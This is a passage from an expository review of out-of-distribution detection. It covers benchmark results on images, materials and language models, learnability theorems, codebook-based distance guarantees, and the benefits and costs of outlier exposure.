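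These images were chosen to be hard, since people had already mistaken each one for a known class. For the strongest classifier, the lowest FPR95 was about four times as high on the new set as on NINCO. Still, most such errors went undetected even with a much larger network and a better distance. Again, none of the 21 detectors uses a learned bottleneck or codebook.

Outside image classification, the results can be worse. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, across 264 combinations of data and model. Every detector that learned without OOD labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and the best, which used the angle between feature vectors, averaged 0.531. Supervised probes of the networks averaged only 0.543, which suggests that the features contained little usable evidence of whether an input was OOD.

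Tests on language are scarcer. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was at least 95% for all four output scores, which is no better than guessing. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a user may well want the model to accept them. The scores fail more clearly on pairs from a question-answering dataset, because the task is different. FPR95 on those pairs was between 83% and 88% in the detailed results, although the main text gives a figure above 92%. BART is also small and old by current standards, and Gillis and Trappenberg still treat uncertainty in large language models as an emerging area.

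### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a conference paper from 2022 that asks when any algorithm could succeed. They start with a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for this set if some algorithm, given enough ID data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every pair. When the share α of OOD inputs is unknown, this requires that

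lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on ID inputs + α × lowest error on OOD inputs.

In other words, a single detector must do as well as possible on both ID and OOD inputs. Overlap between the distributions prevents this. In the first section's example, inputs of kinds A, B and C had probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 if ID, and 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 if OOD. Accepting everything gives no errors on ID inputs, and flagging everything gives none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half of all inputs are OOD, the best detector flags B and C and is wrong 10% of the time. If only 1% are OOD, the best detector accepts everything. The ID training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which detector is best.

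Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. Although AUROC doesn't depend on α, different OOD distributions can require different rankings. They also show that, even when overlap is ruled out, OOD detection with fully connected networks is learnable for every OOD distribution only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of CIFAR-10's size, and a detector that had to allow for every OOD distribution could safely accept only the exact images it had trained on.

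Progress therefore requires an assumption about where OOD inputs can lie. Garov and Chaudhuri, for example, consider a minimum distance from ID inputs. Their algorithm accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the training data could have produced it. If OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ from ID ones, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training input, which makes it a nearest-neighbor detector. They also prove that detection is learnable without such a gap if the distributions don't overlap and either the ID or the OOD density changes smoothly enough.

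A codebook of points can keep the guarantee for separated data. Suppose every code has a training input within a distance ε. By the triangle inequality, any input within τ − ε of a code is within τ of a training input, so it can't be OOD. ID inputs farther than τ − ε from every code cause false alarms, so a small gap requires a large codebook. A class mean at the center of a ring of radius 3 has ε = 3, so it gives no guarantee unless τ is greater than 3. The argument doesn't apply directly to DAB, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

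### Supplying the missing assumption with outliers

Outlier exposure trains the network on example outliers instead of relying on the assumption. It adds a second term to the usual classification loss, and this term is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes on images from a collection of outliers.

In OpenOOD, training with outliers raised AUROC on the near sets for CIFAR-100 to 0.883, compared with 0.803 for the same kind of network trained without them. The outliers came from ImageNet classes and resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. On ImageNet-200, AUROC rose by only 0.015 on the near sets and fell from 0.901 to 0.890 on the far sets.

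Li and colleagues tested more directly whether detection depends on training with outliers similar to those in the test. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for anything unfamiliar. The network classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but it often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

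Vision-language models can take their outliers from a vocabulary instead of an image collection. NegLabel, one of the methods Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a long list of other words. Its score is the known names' share of the total similarity. The list works like a codebook for unfamiliar inputs, and someone still has to choose the words.

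Training on outliers can also make a classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, then tested both versions on corrupted images and photographs of the same classes from other sources. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these covariate shifts by over 10%. They also report a marked loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas Zhang and colleagues, using the same architecture and outliers, measured only a small drop, from 95.1% to 94.6%. The larger loss under covariate shift makes sense because outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a broad range of images, and an unusual photograph of a cat can resemble the outliers more than it resembles the cats in the training set.
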